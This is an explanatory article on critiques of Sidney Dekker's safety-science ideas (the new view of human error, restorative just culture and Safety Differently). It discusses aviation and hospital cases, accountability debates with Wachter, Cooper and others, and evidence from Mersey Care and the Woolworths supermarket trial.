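# Criticisms of Sidney Dekker's New View, Just Culture and Safety Differently

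## What Dekker argues and who disagrees

Sidney Dekker is a professor at Griffith University in Brisbane and one of the best-known writers in safety science, the study of accidents and how to prevent them. He trained as a psychologist, earned a doctorate in cognitive systems engineering at Ohio State University, and has flown the Boeing 737 as an airline pilot. Since the early 2000s he has argued that "human error" is a poor explanation of accidents, that organisations should respond to harm by repairing it rather than punishing someone, and that safety management relies too much on rules and paperwork. These arguments are known respectively as the new view, restorative just culture and Safety Differently. They have a following among safety managers in aviation, health care and heavy industry, but also determined critics.

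### The old view and the new view

Dekker's *Accidents are Normal and Human Error Does Not Exist* describes two views of human error. In the old view, systems are basically safe, and the errors of unreliable people cause accidents. Progress comes from protecting the system against its people through selection, training, procedures, automation and discipline. In the new view, error is a symptom of trouble deeper in the organisation. No system is inherently safe, because the people in it must pursue several goals at once (punctuality, cost, production, safety), and they create safety by how they handle conflicts between those goals. Their tools, tasks and working conditions explain their errors.

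Dekker traces the new view to Fitts and Jones, two psychologists who in 1947 studied 460 "pilot error" experiences in military aircraft and connected the errors to the design of the cockpit controls. Le Coze (2022), in *The 'new view' of human error*, finds a more recent origin in the cognitive systems engineering of the 1980s and 1990s, a school started by Jens Rasmussen, Erik Hollnagel and David Woods. Dekker turned that school's ideas into the "new view" in the early 2000s, and Le Coze counts three versions of it in Dekker's work since then.

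An accident over Romania shows how the two views differ. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Inadequate Response to Flight-control Problem, Misuse of Autopilot Cited in Falcon 900B* (2001) retells the official findings. On 14 September 1999, a Falcon 900B jet that Olympic Airways operated for the Greek government was descending towards Bucharest. Hydraulics move the jet's control surfaces, and a separate device makes the pilot's control column feel heavier as speed rises. That device had failed in its low-speed setting soon after take-off, and a warning light marked "PITCH FEEL" had come on. The crew consulted a checklist, but it did not explain how to tell which setting the device had failed in. The flying pilot switched off the autopilot, tried the column and thought it felt normal.

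Later, with the autopilot on again, he noticed that the aircraft had not begun to level off at 15,000 feet, and he pulled back on the column. The autopilot countered the pull, so he pulled harder until it disengaged. In the next 24 seconds the aircraft pitched up and down ten times, with forces far beyond its design limits. Seven passengers, none wearing a seat belt, died.

An old-view investigator asks who failed to do what they should have done. The investigator quickly finds that the pilot fought the autopilot, then moved the column too much for that speed, and that nobody had switched on the seat-belt sign. The inquiry can stop there and recommend retraining or disciplining the crew. American investigators stopped close to that point after a similar upset over Michigan on 9 October 1999 that seriously injured a flight attendant. They gave the probable cause as the copilot's "improper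 use of the autopilot system".

A new-view investigator asks why the same pull on the column made sense to the pilot. He had 2,213 hours on the Boeing 737 and 270 on the Falcon. On the 737-400, pressure on the control wheel puts the autopilot into a mode that lets the pilot steer by hand, whereas the Falcon's autopilot resists the pressure. The airline had checked both pilots' proficiency that June on the 737 but not on the Falcon, of which it operated only one. As for the warning light, maintenance records showed eight such malfunctions since 1995. Mechanics had reset or replaced components, and the airline had come to treat the light as a faulty indication. The seat-belt sign was off because company policy was to switch it on five minutes before landing, although the aircraft's manual called for it at the start of the descent.

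It is less clear where this second inquiry ends. Each answer raises another question, such as why nobody had brought in the manufacturer over a light that kept coming on. Dekker denies that we can identify "the" cause of an accident, and he wants investigators to keep widening the inquiry, but he gives no rule for when to stop. He adds that systems thinking is no excuse for "shoving blame higher up into an organization".

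Real investigations mix the two approaches. The Romanian report listed the pilot's actions and the unfastened belts as causes, along with inadequate assessment of the risk from "PITCH FEEL" malfunctions. It is also the source of the facts about the 737 and the company's seat-belt policy. The two views differ in which of these facts an investigator accepts as an explanation.

### Why the new view treats error as a judgement

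The new view rests on two supports. One is what Dekker, drawing on the economist Herbert Simon, calls the local rationality principle. He argues that people do not come to work to do a bad job, and that what they do has to make sense to them given what they know, what they are attending to and what they are trying to achieve. He adds a check, called the substitution test, of whether the same action would make sense to similar people in the same situation. If not, he thinks the case may be sabotage or psychiatric disorder, both of which he considers very rare causes of industrial disaster. If so, removing the individual leaves the conditions in place for the next person.

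The two Falcon upsets are close to a natural version of this test. Twenty-five days after the Romanian accident, a different pilot at a different company also pulled back on the column with the autopilot engaged when he thought the aircraft would not level off. He had 3,625 hours on the type, so inexperience with the Falcon does not explain his action. American investigators found that neither the flight manual nor the autopilot manual explicitly told pilots not to override the autopilot by hand. One repetition proves little, but it makes "a bad pilot" a less convincing explanation of the first accident.

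Dekker's argument also rests on hindsight bias, people's tendency, once they know an outcome, to see it as more foreseeable than it was. Mechanics had treated the eight earlier warnings as a nuisance they knew how to clear, but after seven people died, the warnings looked like signs of danger that the airline had ignored. Dekker argues that investigators who know the outcome apply the word "error" to conduct that looked ordinary at the time.

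He also cites a study of aircraft maintenance, which found that mechanics could not complete about a third of their jobs if they followed the formal procedures. An investigator who looks for broken rules after a crash will therefore find some, but would have found them after a safe landing too. A departure from procedure that also occurs when things go well cannot by itself explain a failure. Dekker concludes from both arguments that human error as a separate category of performance "does not even exist".

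### Just culture

Neither point settles what should happen to the pilot afterwards. Under the old view, punishment is meant to make everyone else more careful. Dekker argues that it instead teaches people to avoid getting caught. Staff stop reporting problems and hide their informal ways of working, he says, so the organisation loses the information it needs to prevent the next accident.

A just culture is an organisation's way of responding to mistakes that encourages people to report them while keeping some form of accountability. The psychologist James Reason first set out the idea in full in 1997, and David Marx introduced it to American health care in 2001. It differs from a "no-blame" culture, in which nobody faces consequences whatever they did. In the usual form of just culture, the response depends more on conduct than on outcome, so an honest mistake leads to support or coaching,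 while wilful misconduct can lead to dismissal even when it harmed nobody. Someone still has to decide which acts are honest mistakes and which are misconduct, and a central dispute between Dekker and his critics is who should have that power.

Dekker calls this sorting of conduct retributive just culture. Organisations that use it ask which rule someone broke, how serious the breach was and what sanction fits. From about 2014 he developed a restorative alternative, in which organisations ask questions taken from restorative justice: who was hurt, what do they need, and who is obliged to meet that need? Mersey Care, a National Health Service trust in Liverpool, was the first organisation to adopt it on a large scale.

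In the Romanian case, a retributive inquiry would examine whether the pilot broke a rule by overriding the autopilot. A restorative inquiry would begin with the needs of the bereaved families and the injured, and would also consider those of the flight attendant and the pilots. The airline might owe the families an honest account and its crews better training, and the pilot might owe his own account of what happened. In the restorative approach, being accountable means explaining what happened and putting things right, so Dekker does not regard it as letting people off.

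Dekker also thinks that people make some decisions that the system doesn't determine. In *Global Concept* (2019), a textbook chapter he wrote for the Australian Institute of Health and Safety, he describes a "discretionary space" that remains after an organisation has set all its opportunities and constraints. Dekker calls it a space of ambiguity and moral choice, in which a surgeon decides whether to operate, for example, or a pilot decides whether to continue an approach.

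### Safety Differently

The new view and just culture are mostly about what to do after something goes wrong. Safety Differently, which Dekker launched in 2012, extends the same attitude to everyday management and has three principles.

The first is that people are the solution. In *Employees*, Dekker (2014) contrasts treating workers as "a problem to control" with treating them as a resource to harness. When people do a job differently from the written procedure, managers usually call it a "violation". Dekker suggests that the workers may be finishing the design of an imperfect procedure.

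The second principle is that safety is the presence of positive capacities. Most organisations measure safety by counting bad events, commonly lost-time injuries (those serious enough to keep someone off work). Dekker wants them to look for abilities, such as saying no under pressure to produce or doubting that past success guarantees future safety. One of his arguments is that low counts can mislead. He cites a study of Finnish construction and manufacturing between 1977 and 1991 in which construction sites that reported fewer incidents tended to have higher rates of fatal accidents, with a correlation of −0.82. He suggests this is because some bosses do not want to hear bad news. The correlation cannot establish that explanation, but it is evidence against treating a low number of reports as proof of safety.

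The third principle is that safety is an ethical responsibility and not a bureaucratic activity. Cooper (2020), in *The Emperor has no clothes*, takes that wording from Gantt and Green, two advocates of the approach, but Dekker criticises safety bureaucracy throughout his own work. His examples include an Australian wildlife surveyor who must wear a hard hat in treeless fields, along with long sleeves, safety glasses and steel-capped boots. Dekker observes that the protective clothing may bring on heat stroke sooner in that climate. He thinks much of this bureaucracy serves to demonstrate compliance to regulators, insurers and other companies, and that an organisation could drop a good deal of it. A trial in Woolworths supermarkets in Australia later put this idea into practice.

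Dekker's 2014 article is more moderate than his slogans. He grants that regulation and standardisation "have paid great safety dividends" over the twentieth century, and he recommends balancing bureaucratic control with safety that workers manage themselves.

### Neighbouring ideas and the common label

Dekker helped found resilience engineering, a field that dates from a 2004 symposium. It studies how systems keep working under expected and unexpected conditions by adjusting before, during and after a disturbance. Herrera, Praetorius and colleagues (2025), in *Resilience Engineering*, describe Hollnagel's Safety-II and Dekker's Safety Differently as distinct but related approaches that built on this early work.

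Hollnagel starts by contrasting two definitions of safety. Safety-I means that as few things as possible go wrong, and Safety-II that as many things as possible go right. In *From Safety-I to Safety-II*, Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite (2015) argue that if an activity fails once in 10,000 times, safety managers study the one failure and ignore the 9,999 successes. Yet they say both result from the small adjustments people make because work-as-done (what they actually do) never quite matches work-as-imagined (what procedures and managers describe). They want safety managers to study those adjustments, and they present Safety-II as a complement to Safety-I rather than a replacement.

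Much of this overlaps with Dekker's work. Hollnagel and Dekker both treat people's adaptability as a resource, and neither accepts a low accident count as a sufficient definition of safety. They differ in emphasis and partly in purpose. Hollnagel offers a theory of how work succeeds and a method for analysing it, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, which maps the functions a system depends on and how variations in them can combine. Dekker criticises safety bureaucracy, and his remedies concern leadership and who gets to decide. Cooper, comparing the schools, lists reducing injuries among the aims of Safety Differently but not of Safety-II.

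Dekker has also criticised resilience engineering. In his chapter for the Australian Institute of Health and Safety, he complains that organisations have used it to blame people for lacking resilience and to make them adapt to dangers beyond their control.

Critics often group these ideas under one heading. Cooper uses "New-View" for Safety-II, Safety Differently and a related movement called Human and Organizational Performance. This is much broader than Dekker's original "new view" of human error. Cooper reports that Hollnagel rejects the shared label. Hollnagel does not count Safety-II as New-View, and he also excludes Safety Differently because one of its objectives is to reduce injuries. In *Safety III*, Nancy Leveson (2020) worked only from two of Hollnagel's books, so her objections apply to Dekker only where he makes the same claim. An objection to the idea that people's adjustments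 keep systems safe would apply to both men, but an objection to Hollnagel's definition of Safety-I or his analytical method would not affect most of Dekker's case.

### The main critics

Dekker and his three main critics all have rival approaches or traditions to defend. Dominic Cooper comes from behavioural safety, which tries to reduce injuries by observing and changing what people do at work, and he has his own consulting firm, BSMS. Andrew Hopkins is a sociologist of major accidents whose work owes much to James Reason. In *Leveson and Dekker on Reason* (2023), he defends Reason's Swiss cheese model, in which accidents happen when holes in several layers of defence line up, against both Leveson and Dekker. Leveson is a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with 40 years in system safety engineering. She produced an early book on resilience engineering with Hollnagel and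 Woods in 2006, but she now promotes her own systems approach, Safety-III, which treats accidents as failures of control.

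## Does the new view weaken individual accountability?

The objection is that two of Dekker's premises, taken together, seem to leave no one culpable for anything. The premises are that people's actions make sense to them at the time, and that hindsight bias distorts any later judgement of those actions. Yet a surgeon who operates drunk is plainly reckless and has done something wrong, however sensible it seemed to him that morning. So either one of the premises is false or the new view can no longer distinguish reckless acts from blameless ones, which every workplace needs to do.

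However, an act can make sense to the person who does it and still be unreasonable. A doctor who skips hand washing to save time knows what he is doing and why, and an investigator can explain his choice without excusing it. Hindsight bias is also a narrower problem than the objection implies, because it affects people who already know the outcome. It has little bearing on an auditor who sees the doctor walk past the hand gel every day for a month, before anyone has caught an infection.

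Many cases are harder than that one. *Personal accountability in healthcare* (Wachter, 2012) describes a 36-year-old man who was hit on the head playing basketball. A doctor at a rural hospital without a scanner twice asked a neurologist at the regional hospital to accept him. The neurologist refused because he believed the man had benign vertigo. Another physician eventually took the patient, and a brain scan looked normal. That physician phoned the neurologist at home at night, and the neurologist said he would see the patient in the morning, but the man died of a stroke before then.

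Robert Wachter, a professor of medicine in San Francisco, thinks the neurologist's refusal to come in looks like a personal failing. A new-view investigator would reply that the scan and the examination were reassuring, and that the torn artery was found only at the autopsy. Those facts explain the decision, but the neurologist also knew at the time that the patient had been getting worse for days, because two colleagues had told him.

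### Sorting errors from recklessness

James Reason thought organisations had to draw a line somewhere. In the 1997 book that introduced just culture, he called a no-blame culture "neither feasible nor desirable", because a few unsafe acts are egregious and an amnesty for all of them would lose the workforce's respect. He also proposed a test of culpability, which others have adapted. Wachter sets out a version by the American safety experts Allan Frankel and Michael Leonard, which has four questions:

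- Was the person knowingly impaired?
- Did they consciously decide to do something unsafe?
- Would people with similar experience and training have been likely to make the same mistake in the same circumstances?
- Do they have a history of unsafe acts?

A "no" to the third question, or a "yes" to any of the others, means that punishment may be warranted.

The third question is the substitution test, which Dekker also uses. But he treats a "no" answer as a sign of sabotage or psychiatric disorder, and therefore as very rare. Frankel and Leonard treat it as a possible ground for discipline, which can then extend to ordinary carelessness and incompetence. So the test alone does not determine how much accountability there should be.

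David Marx, an engineer and attorney, sorts acts by the person's awareness of risk. Human error is an inadvertent slip or mistake. At-risk behaviour is a shortcut that the person does not see as risky, like rolling through a stop sign at a quiet junction. Reckless behaviour is "acting in conscious disregard of substantial and unjustifiable risk", and Marx considers only this blameworthy.

The boundary between at-risk behaviour and recklessness depends a good deal on wording. In *Just culture*, Vaughan quotes a definition from an American government agency that gives "taking shortcuts" as an example of the first and "ignoring required safety steps" as an example of the second. A nurse who skips a required check to save time fits both descriptions.

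### The case for penalties

Wachter complains that hospitals rarely act on these distinctions. In 2009 he and Peter Pronovost, a Johns Hopkins anaesthetist known for his work on checklists, argued in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that hospitals should penalise clinicians who persistently ignore well-established safety rules. Their main example was hand hygiene. In *Physician accountability for violation of safety rules* (The Health Care Blog, 2009), Wachter put compliance at most hospitals between 30% and 70%, even where there is a gel dispenser every couple of feet. He wrote that his own hospital would suspend him for failing to sign his discharge dictations but would do nothing if he chose not to clean his hands for five years.

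Infection Control Today's *Preventing medical errors* lists the penalties they suggested. Someone who kept failing to wash their hands would be retrained and suspended from patient care for a week without pay. A surgeon who kept skipping the "time out", a pause to double-check the plan before operating, would lose access to the operating room for two weeks. Before imposing these penalties, hospitals would have to try fixing the system, then warnings and counselling. Wachter later listed other conditions: strong evidence that the rule prevents harm, training in it, working arrangements that make it easy to follow, and a fair system of auditing.

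Wachter and Pronovost treat "no blame" as a useful tool rather than a moral principle. They say that if doctors will not enforce their own rules, regulators and legislators will conclude that the profession is protecting itself. Wachter also sees a double standard in hospitals that have disciplined nurses for reckless behaviour but spared physicians, who could take their patients elsewhere.

The proposal largely avoids the problem of hindsight because it would penalise a pattern of conduct, whether or not a patient came to harm. Dekker and Hugh (2010) criticised it on other grounds in a letter to the journal, citing a two-year study of a large facility. In that study, penalties had led people to conceal undesirable behaviour instead of deterring it, and pressure from peers had worked better. The letter gives no figures, however, and other evidence suggests that penalties can change conduct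 that an observer can see. In two hospitals that introduced disciplinary procedures for repeated breaches of hand hygiene, physicians' compliance rose from 60–70% to over 90% within a few months and stayed there for at least a year.

Another letter, from the Californian physician Harry Peled, argued that the rule itself may be wrong. Safety organisations had pressed intensive care units to keep patients' blood glucose between 80 and 110 milligrams per decilitre, and doctors who objected were told they were behind the evidence. A trial then found that the tight target caused excess deaths, so a hospital that punished doctors for deviating from it would have punished those who were right.

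Wachter and Pronovost accepted this. They replied that glucose control was unsuitable for penalties, but that hand hygiene was simple and well proven, and that gentler efforts to improve it had already been made. To counter concealment, they proposed video surveillance and secret monitoring. That may work for hand washing, but a camera cannot record a mistake known only to the person who made it, and hospitals most need staff to report those mistakes.

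### Who draws the line

Dekker's more general reply is about power. In PSNet's *In Conversation With… Sidney Dekker, MA, MSc, PhD* (2013), an interview by Wachter, Dekker says that categories are easy to draw up but that it is hard to decide which one an act belongs in. Whoever decides has a position in the organisation and often an interest in the result. He cites research by Terry von Thaden in American hospitals, which found that doctors typically thought the outcomes of just-culture procedures were fair, while nurses typically thought they were unfair. Nurses can have power over doctors too, and Dekker says he has seen nurses threaten to report doctors who would not do as they wanted. He recommends panels with members from different levels of the hierarchy, so that a theatre nurse would help to judge a surgeon.

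Dekker and Breakey (2016), in *'Just culture'*, separate three kinds of justice. Substantive justice concerns the rules, including whether they are fair and whether staff support them. Procedural justice concerns who judges and how, and restorative justice concerns the repair of harm. The aircraft mechanics who could not finish about a third of their jobs while following the written procedures had a complaint about substantive justice. Even an impartial panel would have treated them unjustly if it had simply enforced those procedures.

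These are good reasons to distrust many disciplinary decisions, but they don't show that nobody is ever culpable. Dekker's mixed panel would be pointless if it could never find against the surgeon. In the interview, he also concedes that some people are less fit than others for particular jobs, and that health care has stable areas "in which it is unethical not to use standardized procedures or checklists".

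Wachter then pressed Dekker on clinicians who keep "forgetting" to wash their hands. Dekker answered that he would consider personal penalties only once he was "completely, exhaustively convinced" that no reasonable system explanation remained. Otherwise, he said, managers can install basins, remind staff of the rules and consider their own job done, when the real problem may be the workload or even the colour of the soap. Wachter asked whether a doctor might use the soap's colour as an excuse. Dekker agreed that such an attitude was nonsense, but said he would rather change the medical education that produces it than punish individual doctors.

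Both men therefore accept penalties in principle once an organisation has dealt with the system, but they disagree about how much it must do first. Wachter wants a system that makes the rule easy to follow, whereas Dekker wants every systemic explanation exhausted, and a determined investigator can nearly always find another. The objection is strong here because Dekker leaves room for individual culpability but sets the threshold so high that an organisation might never reach it.

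Leveson, who criticises resilience engineering elsewhere, has sided with Dekker in this wider dispute. They wrote a defence of the systems approach in medicine, largely in answer to a newspaper article by the physician Philip Levitt. Levitt responded in *Challenging the systems approach* that rates of harm to patients were not improving.

### Accountability without punishment

Dekker also thinks his critics run accountability and punishment together. Restorative accountability looks forward, to what each person must do now given their role.

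Boskeljon-Horst, Steinmetz and Dekker (2024), in *Restorative Just Culture*, give an example from the Dutch air force. A commanding officer had come to doubt a pilot's abilities because of decisions the pilot had made. The officer heard him out, accepted his explanation and gave no formal warning. When gossip about the pilot continued, the officer cancelled all flights so that the squadron could discuss safety. The pilot told his colleagues what he had done, apologised and promised to do all he could to keep everyone on board safe, which many people would find harder than receiving a written warning.

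A single case makes it easier to compare this approach with the sorting procedures. Suppose a hospital requires a second nurse to check every insulin dose. One night, a nurse who has never skipped the check before gives a dose without it. The dose is far too high, and the patient is seriously harmed.

If the nurse forgot, Frankel and Leonard's questions give no ground for punishment as long as other nurses might have forgotten too. If she decided to go ahead because her colleague was busy, her conscious choice counts against her, but the likelihood that many nurses would have done the same counts in her favour. Marx would class the first version as human error and the second probably as at-risk behaviour, and would blame her for neither. A restorative inquiry can begin without settling which version is true. Either way, the patient needs treatment, an honest explanation and an apology. The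 nurse may need help with guilt, and the hospital may owe both of them a second nurse on the night shift. Dekker (2024) lists getting the practitioner back into the job among the goals of the process.

To show how badly punishing individuals can go, Dekker cites Kimberly Hiatt, a Seattle nurse who gave a child an overdose of calcium chloride. The child died, although it later proved difficult to link the death to her mistake. The hospital dismissed her, and seven months later she killed herself. Wachter and Pronovost's proposal would not have penalised her for a single error either, so the case is evidence against harsh practice but not against their position.

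Now suppose the nurse has skipped the check for months and her manager has warned her twice. She chose to skip it and has a history of doing so, so two of Frankel and Leonard's questions point towards punishment. She passes the substitution test if most of the night staff also skip the check because nobody is free to do it, and in that case the hospital should look at its staffing. Under Marx's scheme the warnings make recklessness the likely verdict, unless she sincerely thought the check added nothing. Wachter and Pronovost would have suspended her before the patient came to harm, provided the hospital had met their conditions.

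A restorative inquiry would still begin with harm, needs and obligations. She would owe the patient an explanation for carrying on after two warnings, and her manager would owe one for only warning her. Their explanations may reveal more about the cause than a suspension would. But unlike the other procedures, the approach sets no fixed point at which repetition changes the response.

The practitioner might also refuse to take part. Boskeljon-Horst and her co-authors studied seven cases from the Dutch armed forces, a hospital and an airline, and concluded that restoration seems to depend on three things, one of which is the practitioner's own engagement. In the hospital case, parents whose infant had died after surgery were threatening to sue, and a retired surgeon with no connection to the hospital answered their questions. The surgical team took no part, yet the family came to accept the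 death as a plausible outcome of the treatment. A hospital can therefore sometimes meet a family's needs without the practitioner, but this doesn't hold the practitioner to account, and the hospital still has to protect future patients.

That requires somebody with the authority to take the nurse off the ward. Mersey Care, the Liverpool trust that adopted restorative just culture, kept this power and allowed suspensions where there was evidence of a threat. But staff who know that a restorative conversation can turn into a disciplinary hearing may say less in it. A European airline that replays flight data with its crews after puzzling events promises them beforehand that no disciplinary inquiry will follow. Restorative practice can probably deal with a nurse who has a bad habit and is willing to talk about it, but if the nurse refuses, the organisation has to go back to something like the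 older procedures.

### Handing safety decisions to the workforce

Cooper points out that employees of every rank have a legal duty to work safely and help manage risks, and that regulators generally hold companies legally accountable for poor safety. He reads Dekker and Hollnagel as asking companies to hand all safety decisions to the workforce, which he thinks would blur the roles of managers and employees. He also objects to the assumption that workers will always do what is right for safety, arguing that if they did, companies would hardly ever have had a serious accident.

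Cooper's evidence comes from deep-sea fishing, where vessel masters decide alone and keep fishing in ever worse conditions. Fatal incident rates halve where formal safety structures are in place. This is a poor test of Dekker's proposals, because a vessel's master is the boss and the figures do not show what happens when a company gives its crew more say. According to Herrera and colleagues, Dekker has pointed to fishing as an industry in which flexibility means accepting danger, so he does not treat it as a model either. Cooper's legal point is harder to answer, since a company that delegates a safety decision generally keeps the duty that goes with it.

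An opposite worry is that workers may end up with too much accountability. Herrera and her co-authors report that Dekker himself described a moral trap in resilience thinking, in which organisations promote flexibility and then hold operators accountable for safety. For example, a company that praises its workers for being able to say no can later question them for not having done so.

Two of the Dutch study's cases show how this might happen. A specialist in dangerous goods told his supervisor six times that a load was wrongly packed and labelled. The load was flown anyway, and inspectors happened to be at the destination. The worker received fifteen fines of up to €1,500 each, which the authorities later withdrew. In the other case, air traffic controllers with a failing radio system asked for flights to stop. Managers only reduced the traffic, and the controllers feared they would be blamed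 if there was an accident. Neither organisation was following Dekker's programme, but in both the workers had the responsibility without the authority. Cooper describes a cruder version, in which companies have workers sign attendance sheets at safety talks without telling them that the signature may be used against them in court.

### What happened at Mersey Care

*Restorative Just Culture* (Kaur, de Boer and colleagues, 2019) provides the main evidence on restorative just culture in practice. Over 18 months, Mersey Care, a trust with about 8,000 staff, replaced investigations of supposed offenders with conversations among everyone affected and froze most suspensions. It also set out to remove judgemental language from its policies, but this language remained throughout its documents. The researchers spent nine days at the trust immediately afterwards, interviewing senior staff and examining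 accounts and personnel records.

Disciplinary and suspension cases in two operational units fell 44%, from 66 before the change to 37 after it. Reports of adverse events rose by 7% to 18% a year from 2014 to 2017, and requests for face-to-face counselling rose from an average of 283 a year to 378. The study's estimate of the economic benefit was about £2.5 million, or roughly 1% of the trust's total costs.

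The trust had decided to suspend fewer people, so the fall in cases is partly a result of that policy. It does not show whether staff behaved more safely or whether the trust overlooked conduct that deserved a response. The rise in reporting is more encouraging, because Dekker predicts that people will report more when they fear blame less. But the period includes time before the programme began, and the researchers assumed, but did not measure, that the true number of incidents had stayed about the same.

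The financial estimate is weaker still. Salary costs, adjusted for inflation and acquisitions, were £157 million in each of the two years before the change, then £143 million and £154 million in the two years after. Most of the saving therefore came in the first year. The researchers also assumed that restorative practice accounted for half of the savings they found. A later chapter by de Boer and Kaptein, *Evaluating culture restorative practices*, describes the evidence of economic benefits as anecdotal.

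The study had no comparison trust and did not measure harm to patients. The researchers did not interview front-line staff, although they acknowledge that this would have been valuable. They had no role in carrying out the programme, but the co-authors include Dekker, whose ideas it applied, and two members of Mersey Care's staff. NHS England (2021) found the change uneven, with some parts of the trust embracing it more than others. HEFMA's *Restorative and Just learning culture at NE Trust improves workplace wellbeing* reprints a later announcement of training courses that Mersey Care runs with Northumbria University. The announcement claims an 85% fall in disciplinary investigations since 2016, but that figure comes from the organisations offering the courses and has the same weakness as the earlier count.

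More recent research fills only some of these gaps. Tasker, Jones and Brake (2023), in *How effectively has a Just Culture been adopted*, worked independently of Dekker, but they studied ordinary just culture at a different NHS trust. They interviewed 20 doctors, medical students and managers and observed five meetings. The obstacles they identified included unfamiliarity with the idea and a lack of formal training for investigators. The 2024 Dutch study is closer to the subject but less independent, since Dekker is a co-author and two of the authors had observed or facilitated the responses they analysed. It also mentions an earlier attempt that only partly succeeded, in an organisation that otherwise relied on punishment.

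*Leadership and Organizational Responses After Patient Safety Incidents*, a systematic review, summarises the most specific figures, which come from a 2022 evaluation by Turner, Dekker and others. After a health service introduced a restorative framework, all 19 of its incident reviews produced recommendations, compared with 78% before, and the average number of recommendations per incident rose from 1.9 to 3.9. Clinicians told those affected what had happened in 15 of the 19 incidents. These results suggest more thorough and open reviews, but more recommendations make patients safer only if they are good and the hospital carries them out.

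## Is there evidence that Safety Differently reduces harm?

Dekker wants Safety Differently to change everyday work, so the obvious test is whether injuries fall at companies that adopt it. In a critique published online in 2020 and in print in 2022, Cooper argues that no peer-reviewed study shows any New-View approach reducing injuries. He adds that regulators in Australia, Britain, the Netherlands and New Zealand have taken up the ideas anyway.

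Cooper relies mainly on two literature reviews of resilience engineering. Patriarca and colleagues (2018) covered 472 articles, conference papers and book chapters, and Cooper notes that they reported none that demonstrated an effect on safety performance. Pillay (2017) covered 46 works on safety management and concluded that quantitative studies of the field's usefulness were "entirely missing from the literature". Neither review was about Safety Differently, but Cooper argues that its advocates have no better evidence.

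Cooper overstates the case when he says there is no evidence for any aspect of the New View. The Finnish construction figures that Dekker cites give some support to its claim that a low number of reported incidents does not prove a site is safe. However, that claim is part of Dekker's criticism of conventional safety management, and Cooper is asking whether Dekker's approach reduces harm.

Cooper's argument is weakest where he uses the deep-sea fishing figures to suggest that Safety Differently might do harm. None of the skippers he presents as the New View in action had adopted Dekker's programme. They also lack the ability to say no under acute production pressure, which Cooper lists as Dekker's first example of a positive capacity. The figures are a good reason not to abolish all formal safety structures, but they don't show what happens when a company removes only some of them.

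### The Woolworths trial

Dekker's own laboratory at Griffith University ran the closest thing to a direct test, a 12-month trial in 30 Queensland supermarkets in 2015 and 2016, which Michelle Oberg describes in *The Woolworths Project*. Oberg was a doctoral student, Dekker was her principal supervisor, and Woolworths funded her scholarship. The company's injury figures had not improved in five years and had begun to get worse. When Dekker asked an audience of safety practitioners and managers why companies did not do away with the rules and let people do their jobs, a member of Woolworths' safety team suggested trying it.

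The trial had three groups of ten stores:

- The control stores carried on as before.
- The "local ownership" stores could drop every safety process, procedure and rule that state or federal law did not require.
- The "ownership and engagement" stores could drop the same rules, but their leadership teams also attended three Safety Differently workshops and took part in a change management programme.

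The stores mostly dropped parts of the "safety pack", a monthly bundle of department checklists, team talks and legal requirements such as fire evacuation. Nineteen of the 20 stores that had the choice stopped doing the compliance paperwork.

Staff seem to have liked the change. Staff in both groups that dropped rules gave their managers higher ratings for empowering people than staff in the control stores did. Staff in the engagement stores also reported more control over safety than staff in the other two groups. But Oberg surveyed the 30 stores only halfway through the trial and at the end, so some of these differences may have existed before it began.

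Oberg did have earlier figures for injuries, and she compared the trial year with the year before. She reports a significant fall in lost-time injuries only in the engagement stores (p = .03, d = .86). The p-value means a result at least this extreme would occur about 3% of the time if nothing had really changed. The d-value means the fall was 0.86 of a standard deviation, which researchers usually call a large effect. Oberg accepts that she cannot prove the programme caused the fall, but calls the programme "the likely explanation".

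That is too confident. Oberg does not name the statistical test or explain how she allocated stores to groups. Judging by the place names, the groups may have come from different districts. If so, a new area manager in one district could have affected most of a group at once. She also does not say whether injuries fell significantly more in the engagement stores than in the control stores, which is the comparison that matters. With three groups, there is about a 9% chance that at least one would produce a p-value of .03 or lower by luck, assuming the tests are independent.

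Oberg considers whether extra attention from researchers might explain the fall, but rejects the idea because the researchers did the same research activities in all three groups. But only the engagement stores had the workshops, so their managers spent more time discussing safety with the team from Griffith. Workshops on some other approach to safety might have worked just as well, and the trial had no group to test this.

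She also considers whether the engagement stores reported fewer of their injuries, and says she saw no noticeable sign of it. One comment in her appendix objects to penalising people through their bonuses for incidents they could not have influenced. If bonuses did depend on incidents, staff in every group had a reason not to report them, so underreporting would explain the result only if reporting fell more in the engagement stores.

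The stores may also have got better equipment. Staff in both groups of stores that dropped rules believed that head office was dealing with their requests faster. One store had identified its box cutters as a serious hazard because they were badly made, and was able to try different knives. A commenter asked why staff had needed to wait for the trial "to get things replaced". A safer knife prevents cuts whatever its user thinks about safety. Dekker could reply that he wants shop staff to have this power to get a bad knife replaced, but a company could also buy better knives and keep its checklists.

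The local ownership stores tested Dekker's boldest idea, that companies can simply remove their own rules, and Oberg reports neither a fall nor a rise in injuries there. The lack of a reported rise may interest a company that wants to cut paperwork, although ten supermarkets are too few to detect a modest increase. Her recommendations were cautious. She advised Woolworths to offer the workshops more widely and to move the legal and administrative parts of the safety pack into an audit that store managers already completed.

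### How far small numbers can mislead

The missing details matter because injury totals vary by chance. As a made-up example, suppose ten stores average two lost-time injuries each per year and their safety doesn't change. The expected annual total is 20. If injuries happen independently and at a steady rate, the variance of the total equals its mean, so the standard deviation is √20, or about 4.5.

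The difference between two such years varies even more, because their variances add. Its standard deviation is √40, or about 6. A drop from 23 injuries to 17 would therefore be unremarkable, since a fall of six or more would happen by chance in roughly one comparison in five. The fall would have to be about 13 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

Oberg does not state Woolworths' injury counts, so these numbers are only an example. But the axis on her chart of lost-time injuries runs only from 0 to 3, so if the chart shows averages per store, the real counts were about this small. Her test may have allowed for random variation, as a suitable test would, but readers cannot check this without the counts. Real injuries may also vary more than the example assumes, because one bad floor can cause several injuries.

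The trial seems never to have been peer reviewed. *The evidence is in less safety probably is more safety*, a Safety on Tap podcast episode from about April 2017, described Oberg's doctorate as almost complete, but no thesis or journal article on the trial appears to be available. Cooper does not discuss the trial, and a report written for the company would not have met his standard anyway.

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a later controlled trial that measured injuries under Safety Differently. Research on Safety-II has grown, but most of it addresses other questions. *Building a safer future* (Sarvari, Edwards and colleagues, 2024) used citation software to map 35 construction papers on Safety-I and Safety-II, which shows what researchers discuss but not whether sites became safer.

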